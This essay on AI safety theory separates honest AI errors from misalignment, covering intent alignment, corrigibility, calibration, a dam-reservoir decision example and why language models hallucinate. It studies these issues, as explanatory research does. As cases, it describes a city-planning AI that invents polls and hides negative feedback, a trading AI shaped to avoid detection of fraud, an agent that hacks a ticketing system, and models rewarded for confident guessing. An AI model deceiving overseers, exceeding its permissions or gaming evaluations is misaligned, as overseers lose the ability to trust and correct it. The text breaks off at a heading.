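# Catastrophic error by AI systems with benign motives and honest beliefs

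## Motive, belief and competence as separate sources of harm

An AI system makes an honest error when it does or says something harmful because of a sincere false belief or poor execution, not a bad motive. People make the same kind of error every day. Suppose a company director asks her assistant to book a hotel within walking distance of a conference where she will speak. The assistant finds the venue on a map, books a room and tells her the walk takes five minutes. He wants the trip to go well and believes what he tells her, but the map is out of date. The conference has moved across the city, and the director misses her talk.

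The director could have missed the talk for other reasons. An assistant with a bad motive might book a distant hotel for the commission and lie about how long the walk is. An assistant who knows exactly which hotel is right might carelessly click on its namesake across town. On the morning of the talk, these cases look the same to the director, who is standing in the wrong part of the city. But they need different remedies, because a new map won't stop an assistant from taking commissions, and a loyal assistant's replacement would be misled by the same old map.

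These distinctions also apply to AI systems that give medical advice, write software or run equipment, whose errors can do far more harm than making someone miss a talk. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale that cannot be undone. A system's *motive* is what it is trying to bring about. Its *belief* is what it takes to be true, as shown by its predictions, statements and choices. Its *competence* is how well it forms true beliefs and carries out what it is trying to do, so using an old map and making a wrong click are both failures of competence. None of these terms implies consciousness. In this thin sense, a chess program that moves its queen to escape capture "believes" that the queen is under attack.

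### Trying to help and succeeding at it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based a definition of alignment on this separation in April 2018. He called an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He argued that a human assistant doing their best for an employer is aligned in this sense but can still make mistakes. The assistant may misread an instruction. They may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or too little about the employer to see that the employer would mind. They may even try to build an aligned AI system and end up building an unaligned one. More knowledge would make them a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

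Christiano's definition counts an AI system as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. In one of his examples, a system buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counted this as aligned behaviour. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what the operator wants". On the *de re* reading, the system would have to be aiming at the thing the operator really wants, the oranges. Christiano also allowed that an aligned system could make moral and psychological errors. Such a system would try to find out what its operator prefers, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying a question would be, but it could get that judgment wrong too.

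Christiano later used the narrower name *intent alignment* for the idea in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research. He contrasted it with the case of a system whose goals conflict with humanity's, such as one that aims to make a great many paperclips while people want human flourishing.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, read the 2018 definition as dividing the problem into building a system that is trying to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed. Under an older approach, researchers first define the desired behaviour and then work out how to optimise for it. Shah argued that this is fragile because a powerful optimiser given a slightly wrong definition can produce very bad results. He added that he could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could derive the optimal behaviour for his goals. He conceded that his division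 is informal and makes little sense for very simple systems, since a program that recognises handwritten digits is not "trying" to help anyone. He considered motivation the urgent part of the problem, which other researchers disputed from the start.

### What the system knew

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) draw a similar distinction based on what the system knows. They sort the ways advanced AI could cause harm into four overlapping areas: misuse by a malicious user, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from many parties interacting. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. A *mistake* occurs when the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm that the developers did not intend. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running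 a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake then depends on what "know" means for a machine, and Shah and colleagues define the word very broadly. They distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons for a harmful output. An *intrinsic* reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the surrounding world. For example, an AI system might make a normally funny joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral. The joke does harm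 because of a fact outside the system, so it counts as a mistake. If the system had registered the funeral and made the joke anyway, the reason would have been intrinsic and the joke a case of misalignment.

An *overseer* is the person, team or second system that checks an AI system's work and can stop it. In principle, an overseer who learned everything the system knew, and judged it correctly, could rule out misalignment by examining the system alone, but would miss a mistake caused by something the system didn't know. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties nobody expected. An overseer could read every internal state of the system and find no trace of the danger, because the system didn't know about it. A more everyday example is a medical system that sees only digital records and so misses key information that staff have passed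 on by word of mouth.

An AI system that sincerely believes its actions are legitimate may still be misaligned. Shah and colleagues describe a system that trades on the stock market. Its training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it gets caught at insider trading, so undetected fraud earns a reward. Such training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. They class this as misalignment because the fault lies in the training signal and in what the system learned from it. One possible fault they list is a component that tracks whether an action will be caught, in which case the sincere belief would depend on a mechanism for avoiding detection. The classification is less clear under Christiano's definition. A system that is trying to make money lawfully but is wrong about the law seems intent-aligned,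 while one whose beliefs shift to fit whatever escapes notice does not, even if it reports them sincerely.

Some of the paper's own examples are borderline. It lists as a mistake the case of AI systems that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. But the sarcasm was there in the text, so the failure to recognise it came from the system at least as much as from the world. It seems fairest to treat the distinction as a guide to where to look for the cause. That is roughly how the paper presents it, describing its four areas as neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

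DeepMind's public summary of the work, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses looser wording. It has "accidents" where the full paper has "mistakes", and defines misalignment as pursuing a goal different from human intentions. Its example is an AI system that is asked for cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. This wording returns the emphasis to goals and leaves open whether the sincere trader is misaligned or just misinformed.

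### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

*Honesty* is saying what one believes, and *accuracy* is believing what is true. The hotel assistant was honest but inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately in language models. It assesses honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. A system can be honest without being accurate, or accurate without being honest. It can also be neither and still say something true, as when it wrongly believes a bridge is sound and lies to the engineers that the bridge is cracked.

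*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more formal version, using "truthfulness" to mean saying what is true. It distinguishes a model of how the environment works from the agent's own model of it. An answer to a question is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model. Even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest by reporting its best guess, but it may lack the knowledge needed to be truthful.

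This definition of honesty allows a system to give an answer that it rates as more likely wrong than right, which matters for safety. If a system diagnosing a fault gives 40% probability to a leak, 35% to a blocked valve and 25% to a broken sensor, the answer "a leak" is honest by this standard, even though the system puts the chance that it is wrong at 60%. An operator who hears only the answer cannot know how uncertain it is.

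A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so claims it makes with 90% confidence should be true nine times in ten. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The first states 90% confidence in every answer and the second states 70%, and both report their confidence sincerely. They are equally honest and equally accurate, but only the second is calibrated. An overseer who rechecks every answer with a stated confidence below 80% will recheck all of the second system's answers but none of the first's, and so will miss the first system's 300 errors.

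*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) does not separate honesty from accuracy. It defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, and counts better calibration among the ways to improve it. This definition is reasonable for a user who wants reliable answers, but it makes "honest error" a contradiction in terms, since any system that sincerely states a falsehood has already failed at honesty. It also obscures the difference between a system that needs better information and one that needs to stop lying.

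### Being open to correction

An AI system can mean well and still lack *corrigibility*, the willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down by its overseers. In another of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system helping to plan a new city decides to give every neighbourhood the same layout, which it considers optimal. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes that it is acting in their interest and that they would agree "if they knew better". So it invents polls that show public support and hides the negative feedback. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment.

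A second planner holds the same false belief that uniform neighbourhoods are best, but it publishes the real polls and drops the plan when residents object. Its error is honest and wastes a few weeks of drafting. Corrigibility lets other people use what they know to limit the damage, provided that they notice the error in time and can still reverse the step, but it does not make the planner's beliefs more accurate.

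The failures differ in what an overseer would expect to see and in what would put them right:

| Failure | What it looks like from outside | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad motive | Harm continues after the system has the right facts; its account may shift to avoid detection | Changing what the system is trying to do; until then, limiting what it can reach |
| False belief | Statements and actions agree with each other and disagree with the world | Better information, or more skill in weighing it |
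| Poor execution | A correct account of the task, followed by the wrong action | More skill at the task; a check on actions before they take effect |
| Poor calibration | Stated confidence differs from the share of correct answers, which shows only over many cases | Training that compares confidence with outcomes |

A single incident will often fit several rows. A system with a bad motive also has reason to make the harm it causes look like a mistake, because people tend to forgive mistakes.

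### How far the words reach

This section treats belief and motive as functional notions that an observer infers from a system's behavior and, where possible, its internal workings. *The MASK Benchmark* looks for consistency in models' responses and leaves aside whether models believe things in the human sense. This method works only when the responses follow a stable pattern. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between dishonesty and incompetence, and notes that researchers can sometimes tell from a system's internals what it assesses to be true. Where they cannot, it calls honesty "operationally undefined".

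Motive is even harder to identify. Christiano warned against equating a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet few people make that their aim. Vanessa Kosoy, a critic of his definition, raised a further difficulty about systems that infer a person's goals from the person's behaviour. If the assumptions behind the inference are bad enough, the system will arrive at goals that have nothing to do with the person's own. Kosoy argued that whether such a system is still trying to do what the person wants seems to depend on how one interprets the algorithm. The objection is strongest when the error is total. In milder cases, one can test the motive by telling the apple-buyer about the oranges and seeing whether it changes its shopping.

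The word "alignment" is also now used much more broadly than Christiano uses it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three competing ideals under the name. Under Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and any shortfall from fully competent output counts as misalignment. A language model that sincerely states a falsehood is misaligned in this sense, and so is the hotel assistant. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, whatever its developers intended. Under Takeover Avoidance, the ideal closest to Christiano's concern, a system is misaligned only if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

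The ideals can conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by incompetence, such as a model repeating misinformation from its training data, from harms caused by misdirected competence, such as a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. Work that makes models state fewer falsehoods reduces harms from incompetence, but it also makes a system with bad aims more capable. A researcher who worries about AI takeover may therefore object to this work unless it comes with other safeguards.

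## Why good motives do not limit the harm

A system with good aims is dangerous when its beliefs are wrong, and its aims do not limit how much harm it can do. If a system has bad aims, better beliefs make it more dangerous.

Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir above a town and cares about the townspeople and the valley's farmers exactly as much as its overseers do. The last survey missed a crack in the dam, so the system believes the dam is much stronger than it is. Before a dry summer, it fills the reservoir higher than usual to give the farmers more water, and the dam bursts.

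### The expected-value argument

In standard decision theory, an agent picks the act with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely the agent thinks it is. The values come from the agent's motives and the probabilities from its beliefs. A perfectly benevolent agent puts the right value on the farmers' water and on a flooded town, but its benevolence gives it no information about whether the dam is cracked. If it wrongly believes the dam is sound, it can reason correctly from that belief and still choose a disastrous act.

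Say that filling the reservoir is worth 1 if the dam holds and minus 1,000 if it bursts, and that leaving the water alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of a burst, the expected value of filling the reservoir is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*p*

Filling it is therefore the better choice only when the chance of a burst is below 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%. The system relies on the old survey and puts the chance at 0.01%, so it calculates an expected value of about +0.9 and goes ahead. If the true chance is 1%, the system's estimate is off by less than one percentage point, but the true expected value is about −9.

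The same mistake would do no harm if less were at stake. If a burst would only flood an empty field, a loss of 10, filling the reservoir would be worthwhile at any risk below 1 in 11. The system would still believe the risk was 0.01% when it was really 1%, but filling the reservoir would be the right choice at either figure.

In general, an act that gains 1 and risks losing *L* breaks even when the chance of disaster is 1 in *L* + 1. As the possible loss grows, the agent has to distinguish between smaller probabilities, and its overseers need far more experience to check them. The last column below gives the number of consecutive safe runs needed to rule out a break-even risk with 95% confidence.

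| Loss if the act goes wrong | Break-even chance | Safe runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | about 3 million |

An agent cannot measure the risk of a rare disaster through repeated trials, such as filling a cracked dam thousands of times to see how often it bursts. It has to rely on theory, near misses and smaller accidents, and a false assumption can go uncorrected for a long time with that kind of evidence.

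An agent that cared more about the town would do only a little better. To refuse to fill the reservoir when it believes the risk is 0.01%, the system would have to treat the flood as about ten times worse than it is. That would save the town in this case, but it would also make the system refuse to fill a reservoir behind a sound dam with a real risk of 0.05%. The farmers there would go without water even though filling the reservoir is worth the risk.

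Searching harder for a good plan can make things worse. Suppose the system compares 100 ways of storing more water, each with a true 1% chance of bursting the dam. It estimates the risk of 99 correctly and rejects them. It mistakenly puts the risk of the last one at 0.01% and carries it out. Because the system chooses the plan that looks best, one wrong estimate out of 100 is enough to make it take the 1% risk.

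Few real AI systems do calculations like these, but the argument requires only that a system's actions depend on its beliefs. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that during the Claude intrusions of 2026, one model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that its targets could still be part of an exercise, and kept attacking. The argument also allows for limits on harm that don't depend on motive. A fixed rule against filling the reservoir past a painted line would have saved the town, whatever the system believed about the dam.

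### Honesty, corrigibility and myopia

Suppose the engineers ask the reservoir system whether its plan is safe. An honest system reports a 0.01% chance of a burst, and engineers who trust it reach the same mistaken estimate of +0.9. Honesty would still help a sceptical engineer, because she could check the survey the system says it used, but only if she suspects a problem that the system doesn't.

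Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worried in his exchanges with Christiano and Shah that AI systems sincerely trying to help could produce moral and philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Shah thought a well-motivated system should raise only arguments that it believes are true or likely to be true. That would stop a system from arguing in bad faith, but the system could still pass on a wrong argument that it believed.

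A corrigible reservoir system would open the gates as soon as an engineer told it to. That keeps the town safe if she finds the crack in May, but by August it may be too late. The system is unlikely to ask her about the crack, because it has detected no problem. Likewise, in the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model of deference, an agent has a reason to let a person switch it off only while it is unsure that its plan is good.

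One of Christiano's critics argued that corrigibility depends on a system's ability to recognise which of its actions the overseer would consider high-impact. The system must check those actions first, so it has to identify them correctly almost every time. Christiano replied that a system that fails to see that a decision is morally important might destroy a great deal of value by getting it wrong, but it would not be behaving incorrigibly. A system can therefore be fully corrigible by his definition and still cause a catastrophe.

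Some researchers hope for *myopia* instead, meaning that a system cares only about the output it is producing now. A myopic system has no reason to gather power or deceive anyone for later gain, but its answers are not more accurate than those of a system with long-term plans. Suppose the engineers ask a myopic system how high they can safely fill the reservoir. It gives its best answer, "two metres above the usual level", which is false, and the engineers fill the reservoir to that height.

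*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* includes a dialogue about asking an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. In the dialogue, the hard part is finding a good plan that isn't hostile to human values. One speaker adds that training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans might produce plans with hidden flaws. The dialogue is about hostile plans, but a plan based on an honest mistake is dangerous for the same reason. The danger is in the plan itself, even if the oracle has no interest in the result.

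Myopia can even take away a safeguard. A system that cared about the town would keep watching the dam after the water rose and might report the first leak.

### The case for working on motive first

Christiano and Shah accept that a well-motivated system can do great harm. Christiano has written that an aligned system might make "catastrophic mistakes", such as inadvertently causing a disaster in high-energy physics. He argued that perfect safety would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might matter.

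Shah wrote that a system trying to do what people want could make mistakes, but that it seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He generally expected incompetence to lead to small problems, though he allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds a successor with bad aims. He also thought that a slight flaw in a system's motives might not make a huge difference, because of something like a "basin of attraction" around corrigibility. A system that is nearly corrigible would help its overseers correct its remaining flaws.

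Shah also thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their values and take no irreversible, high-impact action until they did. He compared it to an employee who knows when to use her initiative and when to ask her manager. Overseers could gradually widen the range of things the system does, and deliberate for a long time over any proposal that seemed especially consequential. Meanwhile, the system could keep learning and make fewer mistakes. Shah hoped to solve the motivation problem first and leave competence for later.

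Bad motives could be very hard to recover from. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation. If people got alignment as wrong as they could, he thought the loss would be close to 100%. He imagined a world with ten bad AI "employees" for every human, where AI systems also ran most of the important militaries. People who wanted to take work away from these systems would have nobody comparably efficient to give it to, and the systems could stop them from trying. Well-meaning systems that had made a mistake would at least not want to stop them.

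Shah defended a similar order of priorities in a later exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, using an analogy. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and a player has to say whether there were more heads or more tails. The player can build an easy machine that misreports each flip with 1% probability, or she can try to build a perfect machine, with only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine is a much better plan because it gives her the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% if she tries for the perfect machine and guesses when it isn't ready.

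In the analogy, good motives correspond to the easy machine, an imperfect safeguard that researchers have a fair chance of building. Shah said that he did not mean the example as a proper model of the problem, but it shows that his view depends on single errors rarely changing the outcome. The other 20 flips usually outvote one misreported flip, whereas one error at the dam is enough to cause a catastrophe.

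### Dai on the problems left to competence

Dai thought that dividing the problem into motivation and competence could be useful, but he objected that it moved crucial and urgent problems out of "AI alignment" and into "competence", which implied that they were less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems.

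A well-meaning system might damage the values it is trying to serve. Dai suggested that it could give people new powers, or put them in unfamiliar situations, faster than their moral judgement could adapt. It could offer them more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction. Even while looking for ways to improve people's lives, it could in effect be searching for cases where their judgement fails. This is the same problem as with the 100 reservoir plans, except that the search now picks out errors made by the people the system is trying to please.

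Dai thought the risk of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. He put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived soon, though he was not sure how to argue for this. Christiano thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. They disagreed less about staffing. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, none on the corruption of values. He suggested that even a tenfold difference in risk would justify two people working on the latter, and Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one. Christiano also conceded that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities implicitly.

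Dai questioned whether a system could hold back in the way Shah imagined, because it would have to know which actions are high-impact, and that depends on what people value. A *negative utilitarian*, who thinks that only reducing suffering matters, might want to put all resources into preventing space colonisation and see any other use of them as a grave and irreversible loss. Shah replied that the system needed only to predict what a human would find crazy, and to ask before doing it. That seems right for a proposal to blow up the dam, but it offers much less protection when a dangerous act looks routine, as filling the reservoir did. Shah acknowledged that some future situations might be unlike anything in the past, and that he did not know how to deal with them.

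Shah expected solutions to many of the problems Dai raised to come more from people and institutions than from AI design, and he was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to solve them. Dai asked why this wasn't also an argument against the urgency of work on AI motivation, since people could also coordinate to delay AI until they had solved that problem. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and so harder to stop, whereas people had not yet settled on norms for how to use advanced AI. Dai then asked whether the same argument would have been good when AI development was itself new. People had not coordinated to stop it then, so this seems a fair challenge to Shah's optimism.

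One of Dai's examples makes the division hard to apply. In it, a perfect imitation of a person who really wants to help has access to a superintelligent oracle. The imitation isn't very careful and asks an unsafe question, which sets the oracle working towards a malign end, and the oracle destroys the world.

Shah first called this a clear failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted the result nor foresaw it. Dai replied that once the oracle began acting malignly, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Shah then said that the combined system had no single motivation, but that if pressed he would call this a failure of motivation. Christiano considered the imitation and oracle together misaligned in any situation where the imitation would ask such a question. On his account, carelessness in one part can make the whole system misaligned, so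 designers cannot always postpone work on competence.

### Kosoy on flawed ways of forming beliefs

Shah expected most errors of competence to be small. Kosoy argued that an agent with a flawed way of forming beliefs could mistakenly make well-intentioned, sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for its user.

In her example, an AI system called Alpha is trying to do what its user wants. Alpha considers many hypotheses about the world, including that it is running inside a simulation built by Beta, a malicious superintelligence. Beta wants Alpha to take some irreversible action in the real world, so it designs the simulation so that the simulated user would approve of that action. If Alpha decides that it is probably in the simulation, it may take the action without expecting any objection. Alpha would still mean well, but its false belief about where it is would lead it to use all its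 skill to do what Beta wants.

Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially in a system trained to be corrigible. He suggested that the first advanced systems might not think about simulations, or that it might be impossible to construct such a convincing hypothesis. He saw no argument that this kind of failure was more likely than a system pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is great enough and might take a long time to solve. She also thought that by appealing to corrigibility, Shah had conceded that good motives were not enough.

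Kosoy's own remedy relied on the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. The right prior would guarantee that certain actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the environment alone and asking the user carefully restricted questions. No hypothesis that Beta could exploit would then be strong enough to make Alpha act without asking. Shah objected that the safety would come entirely from the assumption about the prior, and that a well-motivated agent could use the same prior.

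Kosoy agreed, but took this as a point in her favour. She described an agent that maximises its expected "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. This agent is as well-motivated as an agent can be, and anything bad it does is an innocent mistake. But unless its designers build specific assumptions about the true reward into its prior, she argued, it "can be anything at all". This is the most general form of the reservoir argument, which holds that an agent's values do not determine what it will do unless the way it forms beliefs is also specified.

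In Kosoy's other example, a system infers entirely the wrong goals from a person's behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from wanting something else. Shah replied that the system, as she described it, was not intent-aligned and was even more clearly not corrigible, though he agreed that the distinction was fuzzy. He thought that in most cases someone with all the information about the situation would find the answer fairly clear.

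Shah's reply fits ordinary usage, but it weakens his case a little. If a total error about the user's wishes counts as a bad motive, then well-motivated systems look safer partly because the definition excludes the worst errors.

### How much each side establishes

Christiano and Shah give good reasons to expect fewer catastrophes from well-meaning systems, but making a disaster less likely doesn't make it smaller. Good motives prevent the disasters that a system foresees. If the reservoir system had believed the true figure of 1%, it would have left the water where it was, while a system that wanted to flood the town would have gone ahead. Good motives also remove a system's reason to hide the damage or resist repair, which matters whenever there is time to fix a mistake.

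Dai and Kosoy show that good motives alone do not limit the damage, but not how likely a well-intentioned catastrophe is. Dai's and Christiano's figures were personal estimates, and Kosoy's example requires a kind of adversary that nobody has encountered. The reservoir example involves nothing so unusual, but its scenario and odds are invented.

As AI systems become more competent, they will probably make fewer mistakes on any fixed task. But people tend to give more important work to systems that do well. Suppose a new system is a tenth as likely as the old one to make a serious error in a decision, and its overseers give it decisions with a hundred times as much at stake. The expected harm per decision then rises tenfold. Overseers who hand over control more slowly have more chance to learn from small errors before they face large ones.

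Some dangers may arrive before AI systems are competent enough to do much about them. In the conversation with Filan, Christiano described such risks, apart from misalignment, in the early transition to AI. He was most scared of the ones concerning how people come to decide what they want, and he thought society would not get many tries at that. A society that went wrong might end up happy with the result, with nobody outside to point out the mistake.

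## How language models come to be confidently wrong

The reservoir system went wrong because it relied on an out-of-date survey, but a language model can state falsehoods even when everything it learned from was true. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

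Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to answer questions helpfully and avoid falsehoods, often using people's ratings of its answers. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining creates confident errors and that post-training leaves many of them in place because the field's tests reward guessing.

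### Errors learned from true sentences

Pretraining pushes a model to produce sentences roughly as often as they occur in real text. Real text often states people's birthdays, so a model that imitates it well will state them too, including for people whose birthdays it never saw. A model that always answered "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of producing true sentences with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true sentences drawn from real text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. If there are |E| possible errors, a sentence counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

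error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid sentences. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the sentences above the cut-off and the share of real text that those sentences make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging an item. A false sentence above the cut-off appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces it with probability at least 1/|E|, which is at least twice as often. True sentences below the cut-off make up some share of real text, and in the output of a model with a small δ, sentences below the cut-off make up about the same share. If errors greatly outnumber true sentences, true sentences can fill only a little of that share, and errors fill the rest.

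Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. For someone absent from the training data, the model's judgment of whether a date is right is close to random guessing, so the misjudged share is about one half and the bound on the error rate is close to 100%. Standard pretraining also tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would make that adjustment.

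A language model will have to guess more often if its training text mentions many facts only once. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often. Suppose a visitor to an island logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The next bird then has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

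That figure leaves out some small corrections. If *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that are facts seen once, their theorem says that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The guaranteed minimum is about 18% when *s* is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, and δ is zero. With 1 million examples it falls to about 8%, because the allowance for chance is larger. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing about a person helps predict the date.

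The same reasoning explains why models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times in the training text. It doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented book and article references, although real references tend to appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Some errors also come from how a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

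Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models can learn. Post-training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

In the theorem, "calibration" has a different meaning from the one introduced earlier. A small δ means only that a model's output matches the text it learned from. A model that replies "I don't know" about obscure birthdays departs from its training text, but its stated confidence may still be well calibrated in the earlier sense. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up on the theory, restates an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala using the theorem's meaning of calibration. Under certain assumptions, a model calibrated in this way hallucinates at roughly the rate at which facts absent from its training data come up.

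These errors are unavoidable only for models that keep imitating text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Post-training could in principle make a language model behave somewhat more like that program.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

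Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is now

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, and so only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This is the reservoir calculation again, with a penalty of 9 instead of 1,000.

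Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers on a test of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The table shows its expected total score.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesses the other 40 | Abstains on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Only the first row resembles the tests that developers usually report. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's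 o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The paper's average scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 imply the following rates, to within rounding.

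| Model | Right / wrong / abstained | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

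### How much guessing explains

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It did not involve training a model under different scoring, so it is weaker evidence that better tests would make models hallucinate less. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive works through what developers choose to build and release, and developers also have reasons to care about errors that leaderboards do not measure.

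Some wrong answers come from learned misconceptions rather than guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may give the same false answer every time with high confidence, so it would pass the consistency check and would not abstain even if wrong answers were penalized. Some apparent hallucinations are actually correct, because an answer key may omit a valid way of giving the answer.

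Misconceptions are harder for an overseer to catch than guesses. Asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday three times revealed that it didn't know the date, but repeating a question about a misconception would only make the answer look more reliable. The guessing explanation is strongest for obscure facts, which are also what SimpleQA tests.

### Measuring calibration

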